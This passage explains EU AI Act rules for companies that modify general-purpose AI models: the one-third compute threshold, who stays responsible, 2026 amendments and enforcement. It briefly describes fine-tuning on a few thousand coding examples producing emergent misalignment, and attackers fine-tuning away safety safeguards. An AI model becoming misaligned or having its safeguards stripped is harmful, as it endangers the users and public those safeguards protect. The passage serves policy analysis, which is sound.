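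Most modifiers do not have even these obligations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier could use up to 10²⁵ without becoming a provider. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, points out that the threshold applies only to other companies. The original provider can exceed it without creating a new model.

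The threshold spares small businesses from documenting a model they did not build, but compute is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Training on 6,000 coding examples produced emergent misalignment. If each example were 1,000 tokens long and the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one pass through the examples would take less than a millionth of the original compute. A modifier could therefore seriously damage a model's safety while staying far below the threshold.

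It is less clear who is responsible when a modification falls below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the Commission's guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible. An exception may apply if the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

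These rules had not changed by late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects modified general-purpose models. The changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI made to create sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement has begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

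The original provider can anticipate some modifications. The Code requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and evaluations that match the skill of people who might misuse the model. Before releasing a model's weights publicly, the provider can fine-tune copies as an attacker might and test the results. This resembles certifying a region of weights in advance, but the provider tests only a few points in the region and has no proof about the rest.
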